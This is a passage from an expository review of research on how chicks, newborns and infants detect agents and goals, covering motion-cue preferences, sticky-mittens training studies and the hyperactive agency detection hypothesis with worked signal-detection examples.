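Only the first figure differs reliably from 50%. The chicks preferred an oval only when they had seen it start moving by itself and had seen the other one being pushed. They were therefore not choosing whichever oval had moved first, touched the other or pushed it.

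The two ovals also had to look equally self-propelled at the test, because a chick might otherwise have avoided one whose behaviour had changed. Mascalzoni therefore had each oval move from behind one partition to behind another, so the chicks could not see what had set it moving. They could then tell the ovals apart only by colour and their memory of the earlier film. Only 25 of the 102 chicks in the main condition had this version of the test, but their preference did not differ significantly from the others'.

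*Spontaneous preference for visual cues of animacy in naïve domestic chicks* (Rosa Salva, Lorenzi and Vallortigara, 2016) is the key paper on changes of speed. A red disc crossed a screen, already moving when it appeared and still moving when it left. In one film it kept a constant speed, and in the other it suddenly accelerated a third of the way across and slowed down again after two thirds. Chicks preferred the disc that changed speed. The preference disappeared when the experimenters covered the parts of the path where the speed changed, although the disc still travelled faster in the middle than at either end.

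So the chicks were responding to a visible change in speed, not to a particular speed. An observer who reasoned about causes could have worked out that the disc sped up behind the cover. The chicks' indifference is consistent with a simple detector. But the cover might equally have hidden something that pushed the disc, and then even a reasoning observer would have had no grounds for calling it self-propelled.

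In *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019) repeated the comparison with three breeds, using a running wheel instead of the corridor. Both discs averaged about 4.6 centimetres per second, but the speed of one jumped from 3.4 to 19.6 and back. On the day of hatching, 88 chicks ran 59% of their total distance towards the disc that changed speed. Another 51 chicks, kept in the dark until the third day, showed no preference (48.9%), although they ran more than the younger chicks.

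The chicks' preference for changes of speed had faded without any visual experience to overwrite it. This is easier to understand if the preference serves to get the chick started than if it expresses a lasting concept, though older chicks may still notice changes of speed and no longer find them attractive. The timing is a little puzzling on either account, because chicks can still imprint on the third day.

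The preference Bliss and colleagues found for rising over falling circles does not depend on acceleration. It was just as clear when both circles moved at a constant speed (a median of 63.2% among 51 chicks). When both circles rose and only one accelerated, the chicks showed no preference. This is slightly at odds with the red disc experiments, and suggests either that smooth acceleration doesn't have the same effect as an abrupt jump in speed, or that the effects of rising and accelerating are not simply additive.

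### A cat is as good as a hen

Animals also differ from other moving things in how their parts move. When a film of a walking animal shows only a few points of light on its joints, people still see it walking. Researchers call this pattern of movement biological motion. In Vallortigara and colleagues' version, 13 dots marked the joints of a walking hen. The comparison films also showed 13 dots moving at the same average speed, but those dots either turned together like a rigid object or drifted at random.

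The experimenters tested 765 chicks, each on one pair of films, with 95 or 100 chicks for each pair. The chicks preferred the hen to the rigid object and to the random dots. They did not prefer it to a scrambled hen, in which each dot kept its own movement but was shifted to a different place, so that people no longer saw a hen. They also did not prefer the hen to a walking cat, a potential predator. They preferred the cat to the rigid object and to the random dots.

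The chick therefore detects something far broader than "hen" or "mother", and its detector does not distinguish safe animals from dangerous ones. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that the detector responds to semi-rigid motion, in which some points (such as two on the same part of a leg) stay a fixed distance apart while their distance from other points changes. All vertebrates with limbs move like this. Such a broad detector still works in nature because the first animal a chick meets is much more likely to be its mother than a cat.

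The category may be broader still. Miura and Matsushima made a scrambled chick whose dots also moved out of step with one another, so that nothing suggested a jointed body. Chicks approached it about as often as they approached a normal walking chick. They approached far less often when the dots kept the outline of a chick but slid along together. Each group had only ten chicks, and the scrambled film did slightly worse than the normal one, so the arrangement of the dots may matter a little. But most of the attraction seems to come from how individual dots move.

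None of this requires the chick to see a goal. Vallortigara and colleagues had removed the forward movement from their films, so the hen and the cat walked on the spot, with no destination and no obstacle to avoid. The category that chicks respond to is at best "animal in motion", which includes animals that aren't pursuing anything at that moment and leaves out any agent that keeps still.

### Newborn babies

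Di Giorgio and colleagues used much the same speed changes with 48 newborns. Each baby saw two films side by side, one with an object moving at constant speed and one with an object that changed speed:

| How the object changed speed | Number of babies | Share of looking at the changing object |
|---|---|---|
| Sped up once | 12 | 47.8% |
| Slowed down once | 11 | 49.4% |
| Sped up, then slowed down | 13 | 55.1% |
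| Slowed down, then sped up | 12 | 49.3% |

Only the third figure is reliably above 50%, and 11 of the 13 babies in that group preferred the changing object. With four tests at the usual threshold, there is nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one false positive, so this would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because the babies preferred the same sequence that had already attracted chicks and made objects look alive to adults.

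In an earlier experiment by the same group, newborns saw two films, one in which an object started moving from rest with nothing touching it, and one in which the object was already moving when it came into view. They preferred the film that showed the object starting to move. Lemaire and Vallortigara also cite a study in which two-day-old babies looked longer at biological motion than at other moving dots. Babies and chicks thus seem to prefer several of the same cues, and The MIT Press Reader's *Born Knowing* calls both Aristotelian creatures, because Aristotle thought self-generated movement distinguished living things.

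One result in Mascalzoni's thesis fits less well. She showed newborns the film in which one object strikes another and sends it off, next to films in which the second object leaves without being pushed. Newborns drawn only to self-propulsion should have preferred the films without a push, which contain more of it, but they looked longer at the collision. Something else must also attract their attention, perhaps one object making another move. This is not a serious problem for the general idea of inborn detectors, but it means that how long newborns look at something is not a simple measure of how alive it seems to them.

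### How a detector could teach

A detector for sudden movement cannot recognise a hen that is sitting still, so Vallortigara and colleagues assume two systems. One directs the young animal's attention to the right class of objects, and the other learns what the particular objects look like. The first system needs little information about these objects.

Suppose a chick has a detector that gives a signal whenever something starts to move or changes speed with nothing touching it. It also has a general learner that knows nothing about animals but can register colours, shapes and sounds. Whenever an object is in view, the learner estimates from the object's appearance how likely the detector is to respond, and then corrects the estimate:

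new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (signal − old estimate)

The signal is 1 if the detector responds and 0 if it does not. If the learning rate is 0.2 and the first estimate is 0, a brown, feathered thing that sets off the detector three times in a row raises the estimate for brown, feathered things to 0.20, then 0.36, then 0.49. Over a longer period, if the hen sets off the detector on eight glimpses out of ten and a leaf in a gust of wind does so on one out of ten, the estimates will settle near 0.8 and 0.1.

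The chick can now recognize its mother when she is asleep, and by her call if the learner has included sounds, even though the detector responded only to movement. The detector missed the hen on two glimpses out of ten and responded to the leaf on one. These mistakes did little harm because the learner needed only a signal that occurred with hens more often than with leaves. A crude teaching signal can therefore produce a learner that is more accurate than the signal itself.

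Mascalzoni's ovals illustrate this. The chicks saw a colour paired with self-propelled motion and later preferred that colour when movement no longer distinguished the ovals. Miura and Matsushima tested the idea more directly. They showed chicks red or yellow dots, then offered a choice between plain red and plain yellow screens. Chicks that had watched dots moving like a walking hen preferred the colour of those dots more strongly than chicks that had watched still dots. In a second experiment, chicks learned the colour better from dots moving like a walking chick, or from a scrambled version of that pattern, than from dots that slid along together.

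How the detector helps is less clear. It might mark what the chick is looking at as worth remembering, like the signal in the example, or it might only keep the chick near the screen longer, so that the chick sees more of the colour. If extra viewing time were the only cause, the chicks that approached the screen most often should have learned the colour best, but in the walking-hen group they did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.41). In a later experiment, however, chicks with a stronger liking for biological motion approached more and learned the colour better, so the two effects are hard to separate.

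Chicks imprinted on a screen filled with plain, motionless colour as well as they did on a film of a rotating toy block. They can evidently imprint on things that no motion detector has picked out. The detector makes some objects easier to learn about, but imprinting does not always require it.

### From approaching to expecting

These preferences are evidence of what attracts chicks and newborns, not of what they expect. An experiment with older infants by Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and Carey, which Mascalzoni describes, illustrates the difference. Infants of 10 and 12 months saw an object fly in from offstage and land. If the object was a beanbag, they looked longer when a hand then appeared on the side where the beanbag had landed than when one appeared on the side it had come from, as though they assumed somebody had thrown it. They made no such distinction when a toy train appeared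 instead of the hand, or when the flying object was a puppet they had seen move by itself. A detector for self-propulsion could help an infant tell beanbags from puppets, but it could not by itself lead the infant to expect an unseen thrower.

Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*, came closer to testing whether chicks respond to goals. In one film, a large disc moved off and three small discs gathered round it a quarter of a second later, like chicks following a hen. In the other, the discs moved just as much, but at unrelated times and in unrelated directions. The experimenters expected chicks to prefer the coordinated film, but 35 of 46 went first to the random one.

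The team ran five more experiments, each with 46 new chicks, to find out why. The chicks showed no preference when they saw only the large discs (24 against 22) or only the small discs (23 against 23), so the attraction depended on how the two kinds of disc moved relative to each other. In another experiment, the team drew the small discs as outlines so that the gathering group would look less like a looming object, but 31 chicks still chose the random film.

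The last two experiments separated timing from direction. In a new film, the small discs moved at the same times as in the family scene but in random directions. Chicks did not reliably prefer either this film or the family scene (28 against 18). But when the experimenters paired the new film with the original random one, 30 of 46 chicks chose the random film, in which the timing was unpredictable. Lemaire and colleagues suspect that the constant quarter-second delay looked too mechanical, since real animals do not respond to one another so regularly.

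Direction made no detectable difference, although it would matter to an observer who saw the small discs as trying to reach the large one. This mildly supports the view that chicks start with motion cues and no idea of a goal. It cannot settle the matter, because a chick might understand that the small discs are following the large one and still find the other film more interesting.

To get from a preference to an expectation, a young animal must be able to represent the outcome of a movement and use it to predict the next one. The teaching signal in the invented example would not give the learner this ability, however long it practised. The learner would estimate only whether the detector will respond, so it would give a high score to a ceiling fan and a low one to the launched shapes to which infants seem to attribute goals.

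The learner must therefore be learning from something besides the detector, and the obvious candidate is the movement itself. An infant that keeps watching animals and people could try to predict where each will be next. Remembering their paths would help only a little, because the paths change each time. It would help more to remember where they ended up, and still more to notice what stood in their way. On this account, the detector directs the infant's attention to useful examples, and the infant learns from them through a general ability to predict. But someone who believes in core knowledge can accept the same detector and say that it activates an inborn principle of efficient action. The preferences of chicks and newborns fit both accounts equally well.

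Evidence from very young infants makes the learning account somewhat harder to defend. Torabian and Grossman cite a study in which three-month-olds identified a cone as the goal of a self-propelled box, and became more interested when the box approached a new object instead. If that is right, infants who start with only a liking for sudden movement must learn something like the concept of a goal within three months. This is not impossible, since babies spend much of their waking time near people who are fetching and carrying things, but it gives them much less time to learn than the year or so allowed by the results with the jumping-disc film.

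Research on objects poses a harder problem for the claim that only detectors are inborn. *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, a post on LessWrong, discusses an experiment with chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived in a chamber with video screens, where the experimenters controlled what they saw. The chicks behaved as if objects continued to exist behind a cover, even after thousands of examples to the contrary. That looks like an inborn expectation. It concerns objects rather than agents, but it shows that evolution can give a chick more than an attraction to a few things. The experiment also shows that researchers can study a chick's expectations while controlling its experience. They could therefore raise chicks with objects that always take needless detours and test whether the chicks still expect the direct route.

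## The case that infants learn about goals from experience

Some psychologists think that babies are born without a concept of agent and come to understand goals by acting, by watching others act, or both. Experimenters cannot control everything a baby sees, as they can with a chick, but they can give a baby an experience a month or two early and test whether it then sees other people's actions differently. These psychologists have relied heavily on this kind of experiment.

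### Acting, associating and watching

Babies begin to pick things up at about four or five months, and Woodward found the first signs of goal attribution at about the same age. *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* (Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, 2005) suggests that the two are connected. Infants may learn from their own reaching how a movement relates to an object, apply this to other people's reaching, and later extend it to other events, including the movements of shapes. Acting might also teach infants something that watching cannot, because a baby who reaches for a toy also wants it. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff similarly thinks that infants understand other people by analogy with themselves.

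The early evidence was correlational. Sommerville and Woodward found that ten-month-olds who were good at pulling a cloth to bring a toy within reach were also better at recognising that another person pulling a cloth wanted the toy. But a baby might be better at both simply because it is more mature.

Other accounts rely on association and do not require the baby to compare itself with anyone. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) describe one in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*. A baby who moves its hand sees the movement while its brain is sending the command, so the sight and the command become linked. The command also becomes linked to its usual result, such as touching a toy. When the baby later sees somebody else's hand move, the sight activates the command, which brings the result to mind. Interest in this idea grew after the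 discovery of mirror neurons, which are active in monkeys both when the animal performs an action and when it sees one.

A purely statistical account leaves out the baby's own motor commands. A baby might notice that hands tend to end up on objects and that something often happens when they do.

These accounts make different predictions about babies who are too young to reach. If understanding goals depends on motor commands or on the experience of trying, these babies should not see a goal in other people's reaches until they have practiced reaching themselves. If watching is enough, they may already understand actions they cannot perform. Older infants are less useful for deciding between the accounts because they have already done plenty of reaching.

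### The sticky mittens experiment

Sommerville and colleagues tested 30 three-month-olds. Each baby sat at a table with a small teddy bear and a ball, with bare hands for three minutes and then in mittens with Velcro palms for 200 seconds. The toys had matching Velcro, so a baby who swiped at one could pick it up. The babies also watched a version of Woodward's experiment in which the actor wore a similar mitten. Half of them used the mittens before watching and half afterwards.

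Of the 15 babies who used the mittens first, 11 looked longer when the actor switched to the other toy than when she followed the same toy to its new place. Only 4 of the 15 who watched first did so. In an earlier test with a bare-handed actor, 16 untrained babies also looked about equally at the two events.

This was much stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters had assigned the babies to the two groups at random, so maturity was unlikely to explain the difference. A few minutes of practice had apparently given three-month-olds an ability that usually appears a couple of months later. The more time babies in the mittens spent touching the toys while looking at them, the more strongly they later responded to the change of goal (a correlation of 0.57). The time they spent just looking at the toys was only weakly related to their response (0.18), but with so few babies,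 the two correlations are not reliably different from each other. Another 17 babies cried and could not finish.

A baby using the mittens also sees toys being picked up, so the effect might have come from watching. Gerson and Woodward tested this in *Learning from their own actions* by having 30 three-month-olds use the mittens and another 30 watch someone else use them. Only the babies who had used the mittens themselves later responded to a change of goal. A companion study, *The joint role of trained, untrained, and observed actions*, had the same outcome.

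Sommerville and colleagues themselves suggested that the babies may instead have learned that a mitten makes a toy move, and therefore paid more attention to which toy the actor's mitten touched. In that case, the practice taught them something about mittens and toys that they might also have learned another way.

### Barriers the babies had never met

Skerry and colleagues used Velcro mittens to find out what babies know before training. Twenty babies aged three months spent three minutes using the mittens to pick up toys from an open table. They then watched an actor in a mitten reach over a barrier for a ball until they lost interest. After the barrier was removed, the babies looked longer when the actor made the same arched reach than when she reached straight for the ball. Babies who had worn mittens without Velcro did not look longer at the arched reach, and neither did babies who had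 no training.

The result held in another 26 trained babies. A further 26 had the same training but saw the actor make arched reaches while the barrier stood behind the ball, out of the way. They showed no preference in the test, so the training had not simply made babies more interested in arched reaches.

The trained babies had never had to reach around anything, so the training could hardly have taught them that people take detours only when they need to. This is a problem for the associative account, in which babies would have to learn the link between movement and result separately for each arrangement of obstacles. Skerry and colleagues think the babies already expected people to act efficiently but could not apply this expectation until they knew what the actor was trying to do. A baby who has never managed to pick anything up may not realise that a hand can lift a ball. Once it has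 learned this by using the mittens, it can see what the reach is for and judge whether the path is efficient.

In other ways, what the babies learned was surprisingly narrow. Gerson and Woodward found that the benefits of training did not generalise broadly. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) reports that trained babies attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. A baby who had just acquired the concept of a goal should be able to use it more widely. The babies' broad knowledge about obstacles is easier to reconcile with their narrow knowledge about toys if they had the broad knowledge before the training.

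### Babies with no training

If the mittens only provided information about causes, a clearer film should work just as well. Liu and colleagues tested this with 152 untrained three-month-olds in five experiments. An actor reached over a barrier and either picked up a ball or touched it, which made it light up and emit a soft sound. In some films the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later, so the hand no longer seemed to be the cause. The experimenters then removed the barrier and measured how long the babies looked at each kind of reach, in seconds:

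| What the babies had watched | Number of babies | Arched reach | Straight reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up ball | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Bare hand picks up ball | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Ball lights up when touched | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| The same, but with the barrier out of the way | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Hand stops short and ball lights up late | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| Ball lights up when touched (repeat) | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
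| Hand stops short and ball lights up late (repeat) | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

The babies looked reliably longer at the arched reach when the ball had lit up on contact, and the effect held in a preregistered replication. The bare-hand result was only just statistically significant. Babies who cannot yet pick up a ball therefore seem to distinguish necessary from unnecessary detours, as long as they can see what the reach achieves. This contradicts the claim that they must first have reached for things themselves.

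It is less clear that the babies expected the actor to be efficient. Liu and colleagues mention a reviewer's suggestion that they may have noticed that something was missing from the hand's familiar path. Even then, the babies would have to pay special attention to objects between a hand and its target, and only when the hand affects the target.

### Objects and places

These films had only one ball, so they could not test whether babies know which of two things a person wants. To test this, Woo, Liu and Spelke added the lighting-up effect to Woodward's procedure in their first experiment. The 20 untrained three-month-olds still looked equally long, about 22 seconds, whether the actor switched toys or followed the same toy to its new place.

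One possible reason is that Woodward's procedure is ambiguous. An actor who always reaches for a bear on the left might want the bear, or might want to reach that spot. An observer could weigh the two possibilities like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reach if she wants the bear ÷ chance if she wants the spot)

While the bear stays on the left, both explanations predict the same reach, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An older infant who starts out thinking that people usually reach for objects will still expect the actor to follow the bear if it moves, while a younger one who starts at even odds will have no expectation either way. If the bear does move, each reach that follows it would be, say, four times as likely if the actor wants the bear. Three of these reaches would take the odds from even to 64 to 1.

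The next experiments provided this kind of evidence. When the actor had reached for the same toy in two different places, 24 babies looked longer if he then reached for a different toy (13.2 seconds against 9.5). When he had reached for different toys in the same place, another 24 looked longer if he then reached somewhere else (13.2 seconds against 7.3). The second result also held when the actor had moved to a new seat and had to reach along a new path. Three-month-olds thus seem able to learn that either an object or a place is the goal from at most 14 reaches. On this account, the mittens led babies to expect that a reach is for an object, rather than teaching them that reaches have goals at all.

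The babies might have been interested only in what made the toys light up. Woo and colleagues therefore showed a hand that fell limply onto the toy, back first, while the actor looked away. The toys still lit up, but the babies looked equally long at both test events. The limp hand differed from the reaching hand in three ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether babies were responding to the actor's gaze, his control of the movement, or the use of the palm.

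Woo and colleagues also repeat a more philosophical objection, made by earlier writers, to the view that babies learn about goals from their own actions. If a baby begins with only sensations of light, sound and movement, it is hard to see how it discovers that its own movements have goals. The theory doesn't explain how babies get the idea of a goal, only how they might apply it to other people.

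### Pooling the data

Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, pooled the original looking times of 650 babies across 30 experimental conditions from 8 articles. They call this a mega-analysis because it uses each baby's data, whereas a meta-analysis would use published averages. Eighteen conditions tested reactions to a change of goal, and twelve to a needless detour after a barrier was removed. The strongest predictors of a response were whether the action had a visible effect at the moment of contact and whether the goal was unambiguous.

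The supplement to their article gives the probability that each feature increased looking at the unexpected event. It reports both a simple model and a stricter one that makes more allowance for differences between experiments and articles:

| Task | Feature | Simple model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of goal | Goal was unambiguous | 98% | 83% |
| Change of goal | Visible effect on contact | 87% | 74% |
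| Change of goal | Baby had used sticky mittens | 83% | 67% |
| Needless detour | Visible effect on contact | 99% | 89% |
| Needless detour | Baby had used sticky mittens | 97% | 80% |

The mittens seemed to help, especially in the detour task, although other features mattered more. The simple model fitted the data better, but in the stricter model none of the effects was clearly different from zero.

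The analysis is also less independent of the earlier experiments than its size suggests. In the change-of-goal task, Woo and colleagues tested all the babies who saw an action with a visible effect and 48 of the 60 who saw an unambiguous goal. The other 12 came from a 2011 study by Luo of a non-human agent, and Liu and Almeida excluded 5 of them because those 5 had too much influence on the result. All the detour data came from articles by Skerry and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Spelke co-wrote both, as well as Woo's article. The analysis did not include data from the original sticky mittens experiment. It is a good summary of the experiments it covers, but other laboratories still need to test its conclusions on new babies.

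### What acting might still add

Researchers who favour a role for action have given up the strongest version of their claim, that babies need experience of an action to understand it when someone else performs it. In *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, a review of 25 years of research, Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025) reject both that claim and the opposite view, that such experience has no effect. In one study they describe, 14-month-olds who had probably done little walking could predict when a crawling toddler would reappear from behind a screen, but not when a walking one would.

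Researchers who hold this view also cite a brain rhythm that weakens both when infants act and when they watch others act. In ten-month-olds it weakened more at the sound of an action they had practised than at the sound of one they had only watched. However, it also weakens when eight-month-olds who cannot yet walk see someone walking.

Training can also help with harder actions. In *Infant action understanding* (2024), Chung and Filippi, working with Woodward, taught nine-month-olds to use a cane to pull a toy towards them. Forty babies had the training before a test of whether they understood other people's goals, and forty had it afterwards. The babies who trained first did better on the test, particularly those who had been less good at this kind of problem. But using a cane also teaches a baby what a cane can do, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of moving from the effect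 of learning about causes.

Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12-Month-Old Infants' Processing of Other People's Manual Actions*, tried to separate them by interfering with movement. They taped the hands of 48 twelve-month-olds and put mittens over the tape so that the babies could not bring thumb and fingers together. An adult then reached towards a large and a small object with her hand shaped to grasp one of them. If babies use their own motor system to work out which object fits the grip, the tape should make this harder. *New research on babies' understanding of others' motor actions*, a news item from the researchers' institute, I-LABS, presents the result as showing that the tape does make it harder.

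The result is more tentative. The tape had no overall effect, and even with free hands the babies did not generally look more at the object that fitted the grip. The researchers did find that the tape reduced looking at the fitting object more in babies with better parent-reported fine motor skills (p = 0.017), but they had no comparison in which babies wore tape and could still grasp. If the effect is real, it suggests that one-year-olds use their own skills to interpret the details of a grip. It does not show that they learned what a goal is by reaching.

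Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues found in *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (2022) that training with sticky mittens did not increase babies' reaching and grasping. This makes it less likely that the mittens change babies' expectations by teaching them a new motor skill, although a few minutes of practice could still have a short-lived effect.

### What three months of watching could teach

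The evidence from untrained babies counts against theories that make a baby's own reaching necessary, but much less against learning by watching. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day and sees one reach a minute will have seen more than 40,000 by the age of three months. That might be enough to learn that hands go around solid objects, usually take a short path and make things happen when they arrive.

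Some results are hard to explain this way. A baby who had learned about goals from thousands of reaches should probably know that people usually reach for objects, but Woo's babies did not seem to. Perhaps they could not tell whether people were reaching for an object or a place, because the cup or bottle a person reaches for at home often stays in the same place. Babies also responded more clearly to a ball that lit up than to one that a hand picked up, even though they see people pick things up every day. Learning might still explain this if babies had learned a general pattern of contact followed by change, since a light coming on is easier to see than the force of a grip.

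The babies in Gerson and Woodward's study learned nothing detectable from watching someone use the mittens, but they watched for only a few minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence about what babies can learn from months of ordinary life.

None of these experiments can rule out such learning, because every baby had already spent about three months watching people. Random assignment makes the groups similar in this respect but does not remove the experience. A difference between trained and untrained babies shows what the training added, and success without training shows what babies know by that age, but neither result shows how they came to know it. Skerry and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both acknowledge that their babies could have learned from watching.

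Newborns would provide a better test, but Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that a newborn human or animal attributes causal powers to agents. They also mention a computer model that starts with a simple ability to detect "movers" and uses it to learn what hands look like and where people are looking. But recognising a hand is a much simpler ability than expecting it to take the shortest path to its goal.

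## The case that agency detection is biased towards false alarms

Adults see jealousy, courage and much else in moving shapes that infants and chicks don't appear to see. Some anthropologists and psychologists take this as a sign that people detect agents too readily. They think we evolved this way because missing a predator is a worse mistake than fleeing when the noise was only the wind.

### What people see in moving shapes

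The most famous film of this kind comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). It lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel made it by photographing cardboard shapes and moving them slightly between exposures. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to "write down what happened in the picture".

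Thirty-three of the women described the shapes as living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. The remaining woman kept almost entirely to geometry, but she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. Nineteen of the women told a connected story. In a typical story, a man is expecting a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

The other 33 women all wrote that the triangles fight, that the large one chases the other two, and that it gets stuck in the house and tries to get out. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. Heider and Simmel traced such judgements to particular movements. The large triangle seems to win the fight, for example, because it hits more often and drives the small one back against the wall. When they showed the film backwards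 to 44 other women, nearly all still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

*The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* cites this film as evidence that people are strongly biased towards seeing intentional agents when what they perceive is ambiguous. But the film isn't very ambiguous. Heider and Simmel planned it as a series of fights, chases and escapes, and used some human terms in their article because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. A viewer who sees a chase has understood what the film depicts, much as someone who sees a face in a portrait has. To find a bias, researchers need to show people shapes that nobody meant to look like agents.

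Later films make this possible. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* (Schafroth, Basile and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used set with three kinds of film. In the first, the shapes drift at random. In the second, they pursue a goal, such as catching another shape. In the third, one shape responds to another's state of mind, for example by coaxing it out of hiding. People describe the three kinds differently, and their eyes rest longest on the mental-state films and most briefly on the random ones. Schafroth and colleagues did not find this viewing pattern in monkeys.

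Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, asked people directly whether the shapes in such films were moving intentionally. They said yes to 96.2% of the intentional films, 55.1% of the random ones and 10.3% of the mechanical ones. The figure for random movement is probably the best evidence in these studies that people over-detect agents. But people did not see agents everywhere, since they rarely saw intention in the mechanical films. One explanation for the high figure for random movement is that the shapes keep changing direction with nothing touching them, which is itself an animacy cue.

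Small changes in a film can create or remove the impression of an agent. Torabian and Grossman describe experiments by Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman in which a single short line moved across an empty background and changed direction. The line looked more alive when it turned to point along its new path than when it kept its old orientation. A circle on the same path looked less alive than a shape that could visibly turn.

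Tao Gao and his colleagues used the same cue to create an impression of chasing, which they called the "wolfpack" effect. When arrows on a screen kept pointing at one object, people saw them as hunting it, even though the arrows were moving at random. This false alarm depends on the direction in which the arrows point. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* presents two displays that are visually almost identical, only one of which looks like a red circle chasing a green one. A theory of bias therefore has to allow for how closely people's impressions of agents depend on what they are shown.

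### Better safe than sorry

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980, and argued more fully in a 1993 book, that people tend to see humans where there are none. In his view, everything we perceive is open to interpretation, and we try the interpretation that matters most before the one that is most likely. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little, but the reverse mistake can be dangerous. Guthrie thought this habit also explains religion, because people who see humanlike causes behind storms and illnesses come to believe in gods and spirits.

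In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea from humans to agents in general and named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agent detection device, or HADD. He later changed "agent" to "agency". *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2019) compares the main versions. Guthrie expects the bias to operate at all times, while Barrett and the anthropologist Scott Atran expect it to be stronger when people are in danger or hunting. All three expect more false alarms when the evidence is ambiguous.

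*Religion and Morality* bases the idea on the more general principle of error management. If one kind of mistake regularly harms survival and reproduction more than another, natural selection should favour minds that avoid the more harmful kind, even if they make more mistakes overall.

We can work out how cautious an animal should be. Suppose it hears a rustle and p is the probability that an agent made it. If the animal reacts, it pays for a false alarm whenever there was no agent. If it ignores the rustle, it pays for a miss whenever there was one:

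expected cost of reacting = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of ignoring = p × cost of a miss

Reacting is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm wastes 1 unit of energy and a miss loses 99, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. Suppose it hears a rustle that has a 5% chance of being a predator. Running wastes 0.95 units on average and staying loses 4.95, so the animal should run, even though 95% of such runs will be false alarms.

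This rule covers only how the animal should act. An animal can run from a rustle that it correctly judges to be 95% likely to be the wind. Missing an agent can do more harm than a false alarm, which explains why animals are jumpy, but does not by itself explain why anyone would believe that an agent is there. Guthrie's account of religion requires an explanation of that belief.

The rule also implies that even a very cautious animal should ignore most sounds when predators are rare. Suppose predators cause only one rustle in a thousand and the wind causes the rest. The probability that a predator caused a given rustle then reaches 1% only if the rustle has some feature, such as a regular rhythm, that is about ten times as common in predators' rustles as in the wind's.

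Andersen repeats the objection that a mind this prone to error could hardly coordinate a hunt for large animals. A partial reply is that the harm done by each kind of error depends on the situation. A hunter who throws his spear at a shadow may lose both the spear and the prey, so he should need stronger evidence of an agent than someone walking home alone in the dark. But this reply works only if the bias can adjust to circumstances, which makes it less like the constant habit Guthrie describes.

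### Being lenient and being bad at it

There are two quite different reasons why someone might raise many false alarms. They may be bad at telling agents from other things, or they may be good at it but ready to say "agent" on weak evidence. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately. It uses the hit rate, which is the proportion of real agents that the person detects, and the false alarm rate:

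d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(98%) is about 2.05. The first measure, d′, is how well someone can tell agents from non-agents, and is zero for someone who is only guessing. The second, c, is the criterion, which is negative for someone who leans towards "agent" and positive for someone who leans towards "no agent".

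The table compares three hypothetical people who each hear 100 rustles from animals and 100 from the wind. The last column gives the total harm from each person's mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99.

| Listener | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good hearing, neutral criterion | 85% | 15% | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1,500 |
| Good hearing, lenient criterion | 98% | 50% | 2.1 | −1.0 | 248 |
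| Poor hearing | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.2 | 3,119 |

The last two listeners raise the same number of false alarms, but the one with poor hearing misses 31 animals and the one with good hearing misses only 2. The latter makes more mistakes than the neutral listener, 52 against 30, but her mistakes do about a sixth as much harm in total.

A lenient criterion doesn't make the category arbitrary. The lenient listener can detect 98 animals while mistaking only about half the gusts of wind for animals because animals sound different from wind. If they didn't, d′ would be zero, and she could detect more animals only by raising her false-alarm rate equally. Similarly, a doctor who orders a scan at the faintest suspicion of a tumour has the same concept of a tumour as one who waits for clearer signs. The argument that misses do more harm than false alarms also depends on agents being real, because a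 miss is harmful only if an agent was there.

"Agent" could therefore be a natural concept even if every animal that has it applies it too freely. The consequences of errors might still affect which category an animal learns or evolves to detect. Predators give an animal a reason to detect dangerous animals, but no obvious reason to put them in the same category as beetles or to work out what they are trying to reach.

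### Threat and ambiguity in the laboratory

Barrett predicted that threatening situations would make people detect more agents. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, participants watched films and looked for a walking figure made of 12 moving dots, hidden among up to 192 others. Half the films contained the figure, and the other half contained the same dots scrambled. The experimenters tried to frighten people with pictures of snakes and guns or with horror music.

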